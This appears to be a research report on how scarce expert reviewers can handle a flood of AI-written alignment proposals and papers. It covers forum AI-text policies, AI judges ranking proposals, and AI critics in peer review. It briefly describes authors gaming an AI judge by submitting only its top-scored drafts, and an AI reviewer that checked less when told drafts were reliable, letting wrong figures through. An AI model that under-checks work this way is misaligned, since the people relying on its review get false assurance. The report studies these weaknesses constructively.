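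People also disagree about what counts as alignment research. *PSA*, a forum post from June 2026, says that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. It lists as exceptions the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind, scattered individuals and probably a new organisation called Sequent. A commenter replied that a few hundred people do "direct alignment work", counting research on supervising models, understanding how they generalise and testing their behaviour. The larger number may be right for alignment as a whole, but much of that work is experimental, and the people who do it may not be good judges of a new definition of agency.

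If 50 people can review conceptual work and each spends four hours a week reviewing, a tenth of their working time, they provide 200 hours a week. That would cover 300 short proposals at TASTE's rate of 40 minutes of expert time each, or ten full papers if two reviewers each spend ten hours on every paper. A thousand short proposals would take the whole group more than three weeks.

Much less reviewer time is available for any one subject. Arb Research estimates that three people work full-time on the learning-theoretic agenda, an attempt at a mathematical theory of agents and what it means for two of them to be aligned. If each spent four hours a week reviewing, together they could write about one full review a week. They also wrote much of the work, so they could not review all of it independently.

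Some qualified reviewers work outside the field, in philosophy or mathematics. The Alignment Journal plans to announce submissions publicly so that any researcher can volunteer to review them or nominate someone else, though editors would still check candidates' expertise. Announcing submissions could reveal reviewers who are missing from counts of safety organisations' staff, and people who volunteer for a paper probably want to read it.

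The number of reviewers is growing slowly compared with what AI systems can write. The 2025 count is consistent with the number of technical safety workers growing 21% a year, which would double it in a little under four years. Sequent (2026) aims to employ the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time people within two years of its June announcement. That would be a large addition to a small field, but some of the staff may come from groups already counted, and new recruits will need time to learn the subject.

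### How forums ration readers' attention

Online forums already face a version of this problem, because anyone can post and moderators must decide what readers see. Archives of unreviewed papers face it too. Cohen (2026) explains that SocArXiv, a social science archive, wanted an AI policy that would keep out worthless text "without spending too much time on each paper". It also wanted to help independent researchers trying to meet scholarly standards, but helping them takes more of the moderators' time.

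LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research first appears, filters posts partly by whether a person or an AI wrote the text. Its earlier policy barred first-time writers from using any AI-written text and asked established users to check and edit theirs thoroughly. In practice, this was close to a ban for new users, but moderators enforced it very inconsistently on established ones.

The newer policy allows AI-written text in labelled blocks that name the model. Text that an AI has substantially edited must also go in these blocks, as must AI-written text that a person has edited. Authors don't need to label light AI editing, computer code, or ideas and facts they found with AI help but wrote up themselves. The site automatically rejects posts, now including those by established users, if the text outside the blocks scores too high on its AI detector. A new user's post is still unlikely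 to be approved if it consists mostly of labelled blocks.

The main reason for the policy is that readers treat a post as testimony about what its author believes. An author who is asked why they are so confident of a claim gives a poor answer if they say that an AI system wrote the sentence and they aren't confident after all. One moderator gave a different reason, which applies even if every sentence is true. By posting something, a person vouches that each statement is interesting enough to deserve a reader's time. Another commenter called writing a "proof-of-work", because the effort it took used to show that somebody thought the idea was worth it.

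Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the rules seemed to cover several of his popular posts. He often dictates a draft, has an AI model tidy it and edits the result. He said he would have broken the rule or posted elsewhere rather than label those posts as AI-written. Moderators answered that such editing was acceptable and that his posts did not trigger the detector. That settled his case, but a careful reader had not been able to tell from the written rules what was allowed.

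Another dispute was about research that AI systems do largely by themselves. One user complained that authors would have to produce good automated alignment research and then persuade people to read it despite its origin. In his view, the quality of the work should be enough, and few people would spend weeks guiding a model if readers then treated the result like careless AI text.

A moderator replied that unmarked AI text would make good posts harder to find, and pointed to the site's long list of rejected submissions. He also doubted that models could yet do useful alignment research cheaply. If a good result is expensive to produce, having an expert check it and write it up adds little to the cost. This argument was reasonable for the models of the time, but it gets weaker as models improve. Once results cost almost nothing to produce, the expert's time is the main expense, and people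 hear only about the results that an expert has checked and written up.

The EA Forum (2026), where people discuss how to do the most good, took the milder approach of labelling AI-written posts. It had asked authors to disclose AI writing themselves, but some disclosed far too much, while others posted low-effort AI text and claimed to have edited it substantially. Since 3 July 2026 the forum has run every new post through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. It then automatically labels the post as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, or leaves it unlabelled. Moderators set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI text get no label. Authors can see the label while drafting and can dispute it.

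Readers then decide for themselves. The forum rejected a ban because some writers find AI useful and some readers don't mind it. It also rejected relying on votes alone, because many AI-written posts look worth reading but turn out to contain "a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas", and readers discover this only after spending time on them.

While the earlier disclosure rule was in force, one reader objected that it depended on who had drafted the words. Someone who accepted an AI system's faulty reasoning could retell it in their own words without disclosing anything, while a writer who had checked every step of an AI-drafted argument would have to disclose it. Another reader replied that votes can deal with bad reasoning, but readers cannot tell whose words they are reading. The automatic labels also depend on the wording, so they are useful to someone who wants to talk with a person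 but give a reviewer only indirect evidence of whether an argument is sound.

The selection model shows when that evidence is worth using. Suppose a lab has 100 human-written proposals and 900 AI-written ones that are a full standard deviation worse on average. If it picks 25 at random regardless of origin and reads each four times, the expected quality of its choice is about 0.7, down from 1.49 without the AI-written proposals. Picking the 25 only from the human-written proposals restores it to 1.49 and takes no extra reviewer time.

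The spread in quality matters as well as the average. If the AI-written proposals also have a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1, reading 25 of them four times each gives about 1.55. The lab would then do slightly better to read only the AI-written proposals, even though most of them are worse. Filtering out AI-written work is therefore safest when that work is both weak and uniform in quality. An organiser can test the filter by sending reviewers a random sample of the work it rejects, without telling them where it came from. If 5% of reviews go to this sample, the test takes little reviewer time, and the organiser will notice if the filter starts to discard good work.

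The Alignment Journal plans to use detection with similar caution. Its founders say that text that is easily recognised as mostly AI-written tends, for now, to be low quality. They would treat a high score as a reason for an editor to look more closely, but not as grounds for rejection.

### Limits, author checks, shorter formats and training

Organisers can also reduce the load without asking who wrote a proposal. The table applies the selection model to four remedies. Each remedy gets the same amount of reviewer time and uses the best plan in which reviewers read every chosen proposal the same number of times.

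| Remedy | Assumption | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| One submission per author | 25 authors write 40 proposals each and submit their favourite, judging about as well as one reviewer | Rises from 1.49 to about 2.3 |
| Checks by authors | 35% of proposals have a fatal fault that authors could find and would otherwise waste reviews | Rises from about 1.35 to 1.49 |
| Half-length proposals | Reading takes half as long and is equally reliable | Rises from 1.49 to 1.71 |
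| Training reviewers | The reliability of one review rises from 0.1 to 0.25 | Rises from 1.13 to 1.49 |

A submission limit does best here because all 1,000 proposals get some scrutiny, although reviewers read only 25. Authors screen their own proposals first, and they have a reason to choose carefully if they get only one attempt. Baig and colleagues did something similar when they kept three of every 80 AI drafts for TASTE. The limit helps only if authors have some ability to judge their own work. It would help less if all 25 authors used the same AI model to choose, since the model's mistakes would affect every submission. A limit also needs a reliable way to identify authors, because anyone who can open ten accounts can submit ten proposals. It is also unfair to someone who has two excellent ideas in the same month, so an organiser might let authors earn a higher limit by submitting good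 work.

Checks by authors save less reviewer time but are easy to combine with a limit. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, offered authors AI feedback before they submitted to its 2026 meeting. Each eligible author could use it for one paper and usually got the result within a day. The Alignment Journal is considering a stronger version that would automatically return a paper if an AI check found serious faults that an editor could verify. Authors could resubmit after affirming that they had considered the criticism and fixed any valid faults. The journal's founders accept that this moves work onto authors, and think it is justified only if the faults are consistently real, significant and the authors' responsibility.

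For conceptual work, such checks are best suited to catching faults like a miscalculation, a missing reference or a term that changes meaning halfway through. They cannot settle whether a definition captures what people care about. They could even make review harder if authors use the feedback to polish a weak argument until its faults are difficult to see.

Shorter formats help only if reviewers can still judge the work. If halving the length doubles the variance of the noise, the extra readings made possible by the time saved only cancel out the added noise. For reviews with a reliability of 0.25, this happens when reliability falls to about 0.14. In TASTE, 500-word proposals produced no more agreement than 250-word ones, so shortening such proposals may lose little. Shortening a conceptual argument is riskier, because the missing paragraph may contain the assumption the rest depends on.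 An organiser could ask for one page that states the claim, the main argument and the strongest known objection, and request the full text only if the page passes a first reading. That would suit the padded posts the EA Forum describes, whose few ideas would fit on one page.

Training reviewers makes each of their later reviews more valuable. Raising reliability from 0.1 to 0.25 cuts the variance of the noise from 9 to 3, so one review by a trained reviewer is as informative as three by an untrained one. A batch that would need 300 untrained reviews then needs only 100 trained ones. This saves 20 hours if each review takes six minutes, and 2,000 hours if each is a full report that takes ten hours. Training therefore makes most sense for long reviews and for people who will keep reviewing.

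It is uncertain whether training can improve reviews of conceptual work this much. A course could use past proposals that several experts have already discussed, and have new reviewers score them before seeing the experts' reasons. The organiser should then test the trainees on new proposals, and check whether they find planted errors as well as whether they agree with the experts. Agreement alone may only show that trainees have learned to share their teachers' opinions.

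## Using AI judges to choose what experts read

If a lab receives 1,000 proposals and its experts have time to read 25, it can pick the 25 at random or have an AI model rank all 1,000 and give the experts the top 25. The ranking helps if it puts good proposals above bad ones more often than chance would. The model doesn't have to judge as well as an expert, because the experts still make the final choice.

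### How models did on TASTE

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on TASTE's 92 pairs of proposals. Each model read two proposals and the researchers' rubric, wrote about 100 words of reasoning, and gave the probability that a particular researcher had scored the first proposal higher. The team asked about each pair in both orders, with and without the research question behind each proposal, and averaged the answers.

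The scores ranged from 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Claude Fable 5, with an average of 52%. People scored an estimated 77%. Only Fable 5 scored higher than guessing could plausibly explain, and only narrowly.

Guessing would also produce about this much spread. If 19 people each tossed a coin for 92 pairs, the best would typically get about 60% right and the worst about 40%. The comparison is rough, because all the models judged the same pairs and probably have similar biases. Still, the models' ranking means little, and Baig and colleagues put the margin of error for each model's score at roughly 10 points.

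The best evidence that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing is that it improved when it reasoned for longer, from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort. It also improved with effort when it scored proposals one at a time, from 46% to 58%. No other model improved in both settings. But all these results come from the same 92 pairs, so a 12-point gain is a difference of only about 11 pairs.

The instructions made as much difference as the choice of model. Without the rubric, Fable 5 scored 46%. When Baig and colleagues asked models for their own judgment instead of a prediction, Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, while Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 52% to 46%. When given examples of the researchers' past scores and comments, Kimi K3 reached 66%, the highest of these results, but Opus 5 dropped to 41%.

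The models' written reasons suggest that the examples mostly taught them about individual reviewers. One model described a researcher as a conservative scorer who usually gives a 3 and marks down projects that rely on synthetic data. Knowing this may help predict the researcher's next score without helping to find good research. If an organiser tries many such settings and keeps the best, it will probably do worse on new proposals, because some of its lead will have been luck.

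Newer models did not clearly do better. The oldest model that Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025), scored 56%, and the newest, Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), scored 51%. The three GPT-5.6 models, also released in July 2026, each scored 48%. Those below-chance scores may just be luck, since a model that guessed on all 92 pairs would score 48% or lower more than a third of the time.

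These results could still go out of date quickly. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes a Stanford study that retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models. Within 15 months of publication, most of the findings no longer held or had become much weaker. An organiser should therefore retest a judge whenever its model changes.

### Whether the comparison with people is fair

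One objection to TASTE is that the researchers had too little time and the models too little information. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. The models had two short texts and a rubric. They had no earlier papers to consult, although judging whether a proposal is new partly depends on knowing the earlier work. A funder choosing a four-month project would normally want a more thorough review from either.

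The 77% also comes from researchers who had talked to a partner, and it covers only pairs that at least one of them found clear. Researchers working alone had agreed barely more often than chance. Baig and colleagues gave the models more reasoning time instead of a discussion partner. That is a sensible way to compare models, but it doesn't show whether several models would do better if they discussed the pairs.

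The gap also depends heavily on four proposals that each appear ten times in the benchmark. On the 52 pairs that include none of them, the human figure falls to about 70% and Fable 5 gets 62%, so the gap shrinks from 17 points to 8.

People find it hard to pick out good AI-written proposals too. In December 2025 a model wrote 40 proposals for Baig and colleagues, who chose their two favourites and entered them in a real selection meeting for Anthropic's Fellows Program. Nobody there noticed that an AI had written them. Out of 74 proposals, one came 37th and the other last.

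### Faults an organiser can look for

One identifiable cause of the models' mistakes was the order of the proposals. Swapping them changed the most affected model's probabilities by an average of 25 percentage points. Fable 5's probabilities changed by about 4 points, no more than when it answered the same question twice in the same order.

Models that were more sensitive to the order of a pair tended to be less accurate, even after averaging over both orders (a correlation of −0.46). An organiser can therefore screen judges without using expert time, by swapping the order of some pairs and checking whether the verdicts change. Passing this test is only weak evidence of accuracy, because a judge can give the same wrong answer in both orders.

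The models also gave too much weight to how well the proposals answered their questions. According to the rubric, every proposal answered its question well enough, and reviewers should concentrate on the quality of the idea. But when two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations rested mainly on which one answered it better, compared with 5% when the questions differed.

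The table shows how this affected some of the models. Its last three columns separate the 74 pairs with different questions from the 18 with the same question.

| Model | All pairs | Different questions, shown | Same question, shown | Same question, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 69% | 31% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 66% | 33% | 53% |
| Grok 4.5 | 58% | 57% | 28% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% | 60% | 67% | 50% |
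| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 52% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 49% | 28% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 47% | 22% | 56% |

This matters to a lab that issues a single call for proposals, because all the proposals it receives will answer the same question. Most of the models did worst on pairs that answered the same question, whereas outside researchers matched the benchmark's answer on 82% of them. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but hiding the call from the judge is easy. Doing so brought most models back to about chance, so it removes a source of error without making them good judges.

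Another result suggests asking the judge which proposal is more novel. Baig and colleagues had five models compare the proposals in each pair on importance, practicality and novelty. The models' judgments of novelty predicted the researchers' choices better (correlations of 0.36 to 0.51) than the judgments of importance did (0.07 to 0.23). Yet the models' overall choices closely followed their judgments of importance (0.56 to 0.83), and the models gave novelty little or no weight in those choices.

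A judge might therefore do better when asked only about novelty than when asked which proposal is best. This would need to be tested on new proposals, since the pattern comes from the same 92 pairs. Asking only about novelty may also work better for experiments than for conceptual work, where an argument can be new because everyone else who thought of it saw that it was wrong.

TASTE began with an AI filter. Claude Opus 4.6 graded its own drafts and compared those that passed with 93 proposals written by people. In a separate comparison, researchers chose between proposals from this kind of process and proposals the same model wrote without it, and they preferred the filtered ones only about half the time. But the researchers agreed with one another at a rate near chance, so the comparison could easily have missed a real improvement.

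### Why models do better at rating critiques

Models do much better at judging arguments. Cooper and colleagues published the Conceptual Reasoning Index in August 2026 to track this ability, and it combines three tests:

- **LMCA (60% of the index)** compares a model's ratings of critiques with the experts' ratings.
- **ACCoRD (20%)** checks whether a model's beliefs and preferences are consistent. For example, a model should not think that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. The index uses 567 such checks, each approved by a person.
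- **DTBench (20%)** has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, about situations where others can predict an agent's choices or where it deals with copies of itself.

A score of 0 is what guessing gives, and 100 is the highest possible. Since noise in the human ratings limits even an ideal judge to about 85 on LMCA, the estimated ceiling for the whole index is

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

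On 10 August 2026, the best model was Claude Opus 5, with a score of 73.6 ± 2.1. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024 and showed no sign of levelling off. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would start to approach the limit on LMCA in about a year. DTBench already has little room left to measure improvement, since Fable 5 answers 98% of its questions correctly.

Only the LMCA part measures how well a model judges other people's work. ACCoRD rewards consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. Even if Opus 5 got full marks on the other two parts, its total of 73.6 implies an LMCA score of at least (73.6 − 40)/0.6 = 56, about two-thirds of the way from guessing to an ideal judge. But it scored 51% on TASTE, where guessing gives 50%.

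Work in other fields shows a similar gap between choosing a question and studying it. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI development. Each model planned experiments, a separate coding agent ran them and reported the results, and the model decided what to try next. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's results with less than half the computing time and at about a thirtieth of the cost. The problems were set in advance, and each experiment gave the model feedback. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading researcher has published, but mostly fail to choose better questions.

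Part of the difference between LMCA and TASTE comes from how the two tests were built. LMCA's experts agree more closely about critiques than TASTE's researchers do about proposals, so LMCA gives a model a clearer target. LMCA's critiques also range from worthless to devastating, while Baig and colleagues removed most of the weak proposals before anyone scored them. Any judge's correlation will be lower on items that are closer in quality. TASTE's pairs make up for some of this, because one researcher saw a clear gap in quality within each pair.

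The other explanations are conjecture. The most plausible is that a judge can assess a critique mostly from its text and the position it attacks, whereas the value of a proposal depends on how experiments will turn out. The researchers' disagreements fit this explanation, since they most often arose from different expectations about experimental results. The *TasteVal* results also fit it, because those models could see how their experiments turned out.

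Training may also affect how well models rate critiques. Cooper and colleagues found in 2025 that extra reasoning did not reliably help models with this task. It slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.1's errors but increased Claude Sonnet 4's. Their best guess was that models had learned to reason mainly on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and that this training did not carry over to conceptual questions.

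The filter used to build TASTE may also have removed the differences that models can detect. If Opus 4.6 had already discarded every draft that a model would rate as weak, only people would notice the differences that remained. Opus 4.6 later scored 45%, which fits this explanation but is also consistent with guessing.

Finally, LMCA may make models look better than they are. Most of its AI-written critiques are weak, while the long critiques by Cooper and colleagues are almost always strong. They suspect that a model could score well just by recognising who wrote each critique. This would not help a lab whose submissions all come from AI systems, so such a lab should test its judge only on AI-written work.

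A lab can also help a judge assess arguments by showing it rated examples. Cooper and colleagues give a model the rubric and three expert-rated critiques of a position, then ask it to rate a fourth. They report that its ratings are fairly accurate. An expert needs 15 to 45 minutes to rate the three examples, at 5 to 15 minutes each, and the model can then rate any number of further critiques of the same position.

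### What a weak judge is worth

Even a weak judge can be valuable when there are many proposals. To estimate how valuable, suppose the lab in the model, which has 100 expert reviews available, receives 1,000 proposals. An AI judge scores them all, and the top 25 get four expert reviews each. Let *c* be the correlation between the judge's scores and the proposals' quality.

The top 25 of 1,000 average 2.34 standard deviations above the mean on the judge's score, so they average 2.34*c* above it in quality. The experts then choose the best of the 25 as before. If one expert review has a reliability of 0.25, the expected quality of the final choice is

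2.34*c* + 1.97 × V/√(V + 0.75), where V = 1 − 0.88*c*².

Here V is the variance in quality that remains among the 25, 0.75 is the noise in an average of four reviews, and 1.97 is the average of the largest of 25 draws from a bell curve. With *c* = 0.3, the judge adds 0.70 and the experts add 1.40, for a total of 2.10.

The table also includes a more cautious plan, in which the judge only discards the worse half and the lab draws 25 at random from the rest.

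| Correlation between judge and quality | Judge picks the top 25 | Judge discards the worse half |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.24 | 1.40 |
| 0 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| 0.1 | 1.71 | 1.56 |
| 0.3 | 2.10 | 1.66 |
| 0.5 | 2.41 | 1.71 |

A judge with no correlation does no harm on average, because its picks are as good as random ones. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the result to about 1.7, which the lab could otherwise reach only by doubling its expert reviews to 200. A correlation of 0.3 gives nearly as good a result as ten times as many reviews without a judge.

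A weak judge can add so much because it reads everything. If its correlation is 0.2, one of its scores contains about an eighth as much information as one expert review, but the lab gets 1,000 scores and can get only 100 expert reviews.

Scoring 1,000 proposals one at a time also takes only 1,000 calls to the model, while comparing every pair takes 499,500 comparisons, or twice that if each pair is shown in both orders. Fable 5 lost only two points on TASTE when it scored proposals individually.

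### From benchmark accuracy to correlation

A benchmark can easily lead the lab to overestimate *c*. TASTE uses only pairs where a researcher saw a gap of at least two points, which are easier to judge than random pairs. If Fable 5's 60% accuracy were on random pairs, the formula used earlier for agreement between reviewers would give a correlation of 0.31, and the lab could expect a result of about 2.1. The same accuracy on TASTE's easier pairs indicates a weaker judge.

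A judge that matches a researcher on 60% of pairs with a gap of two points has a correlation of only about 0.17 with that researcher's scores. It would need to match the researcher on about 68% of these pairs to have a correlation of 0.3. On random pairs, a judge with a correlation of 0.17 would match the researcher about 55% of the time.

The researcher's scores are also noisy, which has the opposite effect. If their reliability is 0.54, as it is for confident judgments after discussion, the judge's correlation with actual quality is about 0.17/√0.54, or 0.23. The filter's result would then be about 2.0.

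That is still a large improvement, but it is very uncertain. With a margin of 10 points on the 60%, the correlation could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.45, which puts the result anywhere from 1.5 to 2.3. Fable 5 was also the best of 19 models, so its score probably includes some luck. If all the proposals answer one call, the correlation could even be negative.

Larger tests would narrow the range. *SoundnessBench*, for example, contains 1,099 proposals reconstructed from submissions to ICLR. With separate judgments on that many proposals, the margin of error would be about 3 points instead of 10. But ICLR submissions are public, so a model may have memorized the papers. A judge that does well on machine-learning projects may also still be poor at judging definitions and arguments.

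Using several AI judges may help less than an organiser expects. *LitReview Arena* found that models agree with one another where they disagree with experts, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Suppose five judges' scores each have a correlation of 0.2 with quality. Averaging the scores would raise that to 0.38 if their correlation with one another were 0.1, but to only 0.23 if it were 0.7.

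The correlation can also fall once the filter is in use. Authors can run the same model on their drafts and submit the ones it scores highest, and an AI system can do this hundreds of times in an afternoon. If the judge gives higher scores to proposals that echo the call, it will then receive many that do. A test on proposals that people wrote before they knew about the judge would not detect this drop in correlation.

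### Reading what the judge rejected

The first test is to have experts read a random sample of what the judge rejected. If they read only what the judge selected, they can't tell whether the rest was any worse.

Suppose the judge has picked its 25 proposals. The lab draws 100 of the 975 rejected ones at random, mixes them with the 25, and gives each of the 100 to one expert. The experts should not know which proposals the judge picked. At six minutes each, reading the sample takes ten hours of expert time. Reading 100 rejected proposals once each gives a somewhat better estimate than reading 25 four times each.

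In the model, the selected proposals should be better than the rejected ones by 2.4*c* standard deviations of quality. Suppose experts score out of ten, and single scores have a standard deviation of 2 and a reliability of 0.25. Quality then has a standard deviation of √0.25 × 2 = 1 point. If the selected proposals average 5.9 and the rejected ones 5.4, the estimate of *c* is 0.5/2.4, or about 0.21.

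One round gives only a rough estimate of the correlation, with a margin of about 0.27 either way. After four rounds the margin falls to about 0.14, if the judge and the submissions stay much the same. A lab that cannot wait that long could start by discarding only the half that the judge rates lower, which loses less if the correlation turns out to be negative.

The sample measures how well the judge does on average, but if the judge rejects one brilliant proposal, a sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including it. Reviewers should therefore note what the best rejected proposals in the sample have in common. If several are unusually short or use vocabulary from another field, the lab can search the other rejected proposals for similar ones and change the judge's instructions.

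If the rejected proposals score as well as the selected ones over several rounds, the lab should stop using the judge and pick 25 proposals at random. It can expect the same 1.49, and authors will gain nothing by tailoring their proposals to the judge.

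## Using AI critics to shorten an expert's review

Once an expert has a paper to review, a model can also help by writing objections for the expert to weigh. This AI critic doesn't have to be right every time, because the expert can reject bad objections. But the expert has to check each objection first, so a critic can improve a review and still make it take longer.

OpenAI researchers tried AI critics in 2022 with models that criticised summaries, and in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model that looks for bugs in code. In both cases a person could confirm an objection by checking the original text or running the program. Objections to conceptual work can rarely be confirmed this way, and most of the later evidence also comes from fields where at least some errors are easy to confirm.

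### What happened at conferences

The largest trial took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model reviewed all 22,977 papers that entered full review, in less than a day and for under $1 per paper. The model looked separately for faults in each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance, then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The organisers labelled the final review, which contained no score, as AI-written and placed it beside at least two human reviews.

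Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, each about one review. They rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, with the largest leads in spotting technical errors and raising points the respondent hadn't considered. They rated the AI reviews worse on the other three, which were overemphasizing minor issues, making technical errors, and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions.

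Only 13.8% of the reviewers and chairs who responded said the AI review changed their evaluation of the paper, and 55.6% said it did not. If reading an AI review takes ten minutes, that is about 72 minutes of reading for each changed evaluation, and nobody checked whether the changes were improvements. The survey was voluntary, and authors liked the AI reviews more than reviewers did.

ICLR 2025 tested an AI system that criticised reviews instead of papers. It looked for vague comments, questions already answered in the paper, and rude remarks, then sent the reviewer private suggestions. In one case, a reviewer had asked how a method performed on the model Llama. The system pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead.

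*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized study, which gives better evidence of cause and effect than the AAAI survey. Of the reviewers who received LLM suggestions, 27% revised their reviews, compared with 9% of the control group. Reviewers used about 12,000 of the 70,000 suggestions. Two researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which. They preferred the revised version in 89% of cases, but all 100 came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions they received. The share of papers accepted did not change significantly.

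The Unjournal, which pays experts to review working papers in economics and social science, compared their ratings with GPT-5 Pro's. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) gave the model the experts' instructions and 45 of the papers. The model's ranking of the papers matched a single expert's about as well as two experts' rankings matched each other, with a correlation of 0.44, after an adjustment for the number of experts, against 0.43. Its scores matched less well, with a correlation of 0.34 with the experts' average, against 0.57 between two experts, partly because the model pulled very high and very low scores towards the middle.

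A critic's objections matter more than the score it gives. GPT-5 Pro raised nearly all the concerns that the experts shared on some papers, but missed important ones on others. These comparisons are rough because another AI model decided which concerns matched.

### How often the objections are right

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon et al., 2026), 45 scientists judged 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models, which could write at most five per paper. The scientists considered 82% to 86% of the AI criticisms correct, depending on the model, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper and 79% for the worst.

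Human reviewers also raise false objections. In *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025), graduate students checked human reviews of 40 papers submitted to ICLR. They found that 15% of the stated weaknesses rested on a mistake, and that the papers already answered 26% of the reviewers' questions. Eight AI models agreed only moderately with the students about which points were mistaken, so experts can't yet rely on a second model to remove an AI critic's false objections.

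None of this shows how many errors a critic misses. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) measured this by planting 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle (such as a changed second decimal place) to blatant (such as an abstract that contradicts the paper). Twelve AI systems reviewed the altered papers and clean copies. The table shows the percentage of planted errors that the two best systems detected. Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built, combines several models with tools that run calculations and fetch cited papers. GPT-5.5 had the same detailed instructions but not the tools.

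| Planted error | Skepthical, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | Skepthical, machine learning | GPT-5.5, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported citation | 47% | 18% | 53% | 58% |
| Wrong number | 80% | 80% | 91% | 91% |
| Wrong mathematics | 74% | 76% | 78% | 91% |
| Other, such as a contradiction | 82% | 73% | 84% | 84% |
| All | 71% | 61% | 77% | 81% |

Other systems did far worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected about 12% of the errors when given a one-sentence request for a referee report. On the machine-learning papers, the detailed instructions raised GPT-5.5's detection rate from 64% to 81% and reduced its objections to the 15 clean copies from 131 to 69, so a reader would have fewer false objections to check.

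For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections to the clean copies were clearly false. Objections to the mathematics were false more often. Among the stronger systems, 30% of these were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, so an expert should check mathematical objections with particular care.

These results are encouraging for errors that someone can point to on the page. But Zubeldia and colleagues deliberately left out novelty, significance and matters of interpretation, and AI models did most of the marking. The AAAI survey suggests that those omissions matter. According to the Alignment Journal's summary of the written comments, the most common complaint was poor judgment of a paper's novelty, significance and impact.

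### Better reviews or fewer hours

Most of these studies measured the quality of reviews or objections, not the time experts spent. At AAAI the AI review replaced no human reviewer, so it gave the committee more to read. At ICLR the suggestions probably added work, since reviews in the group chosen for feedback grew by 14 words more than those in the control group, and authors' replies to them were 48 words longer. The Unjournal comparison and the planted-error audit involved no assisted reviewers.

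*What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT helped reviewers summarise papers and phrase their judgments, but did not reduce total reviewing time because the reviewers had to verify what it wrote. Models have improved greatly since then, but reviewers will still need to verify their output unless they have good reason to trust them.

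Kim and colleagues recorded hours for a different purpose, but their figures can be used to estimate how long it takes to check an objection. Their scientists spent 469 hours making 3,868 judgments, counting both judgments for the 908 criticisms that two people judged. That is about seven minutes per judgment, including any time spent reading the paper. Ryu and colleagues' students spent 244 hours on 657 points, which is also about seven minutes per judgment if three students judged each point, as the design implies.

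### The break-even rule

A critic saves time only if

minutes removed from the ordinary review > number of flags × minutes to check each flag.

A flag is one objection that the expert has to consider. Suppose a critic raises 12 flags and the expert, who has just read the paper, needs four minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes 48 minutes, so the critic shortens the review only if it saves the expert more than 48 minutes of other work. If each flag takes seven minutes, it has to save more than 84 minutes.

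| Ordinary review | Share of the work that 12 four-minute flags must replace |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes (one short critique) | Impossible |
| 2 hours | 40% |
| 6 hours | 13% |
| 10 hours | 8% |

Critics are therefore more likely to save time on long papers than on short proposals. Even on a long paper, they save time only if the expert skips some of the usual work. For example, an expert who normally spends an hour checking citations could save 12 minutes by checking only the 12 flagged ones. But the best systems in the audit missed around half of the planted citation errors, and the expert would miss any error the critic missed.

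*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes weighing minutes saved against errors let through by dividing the time saved per item by the extra errors per item. If a tool saves 18 minutes per paper and lets through three more errors in every hundred papers, it saves 18/0.03, or 600, minutes per extra error. The tool is worthwhile only if an undetected error takes less than ten hours to deal with later. That might be true of a mistaken research proposal, but probably not of a mistake in an argument that a model is safe to deploy.

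Lijo also tested what happens when a checker trusts a draft too much. An AI reviewer, standing in for a person, checked short briefs containing nine figures from company filings. When Lijo told it the drafts' error rate was a tenth of the real one, it checked seven fewer figures, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. People may behave differently, but a busy reviewer with a critic that is usually right has the same temptation to check less.

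To skip a check safely, an organiser needs evidence that the critic rarely misses anything. Lijo calculates that it takes about 300 audited items with no failures to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. A large conference could collect that many, but a small field such as conceptual alignment would struggle to, since experts would have to do each audit in full.

The other way to save time is to reduce the number of flags. At four minutes each, five flags take 20 minutes to check, while 12 take 48. Removing only the false flags helps much less. If 15% of the 12 are wrong, checking those takes about seven of the 48 minutes. Reviewers spend most of the 48 minutes on objections that are correct but minor, or that they had already noticed.

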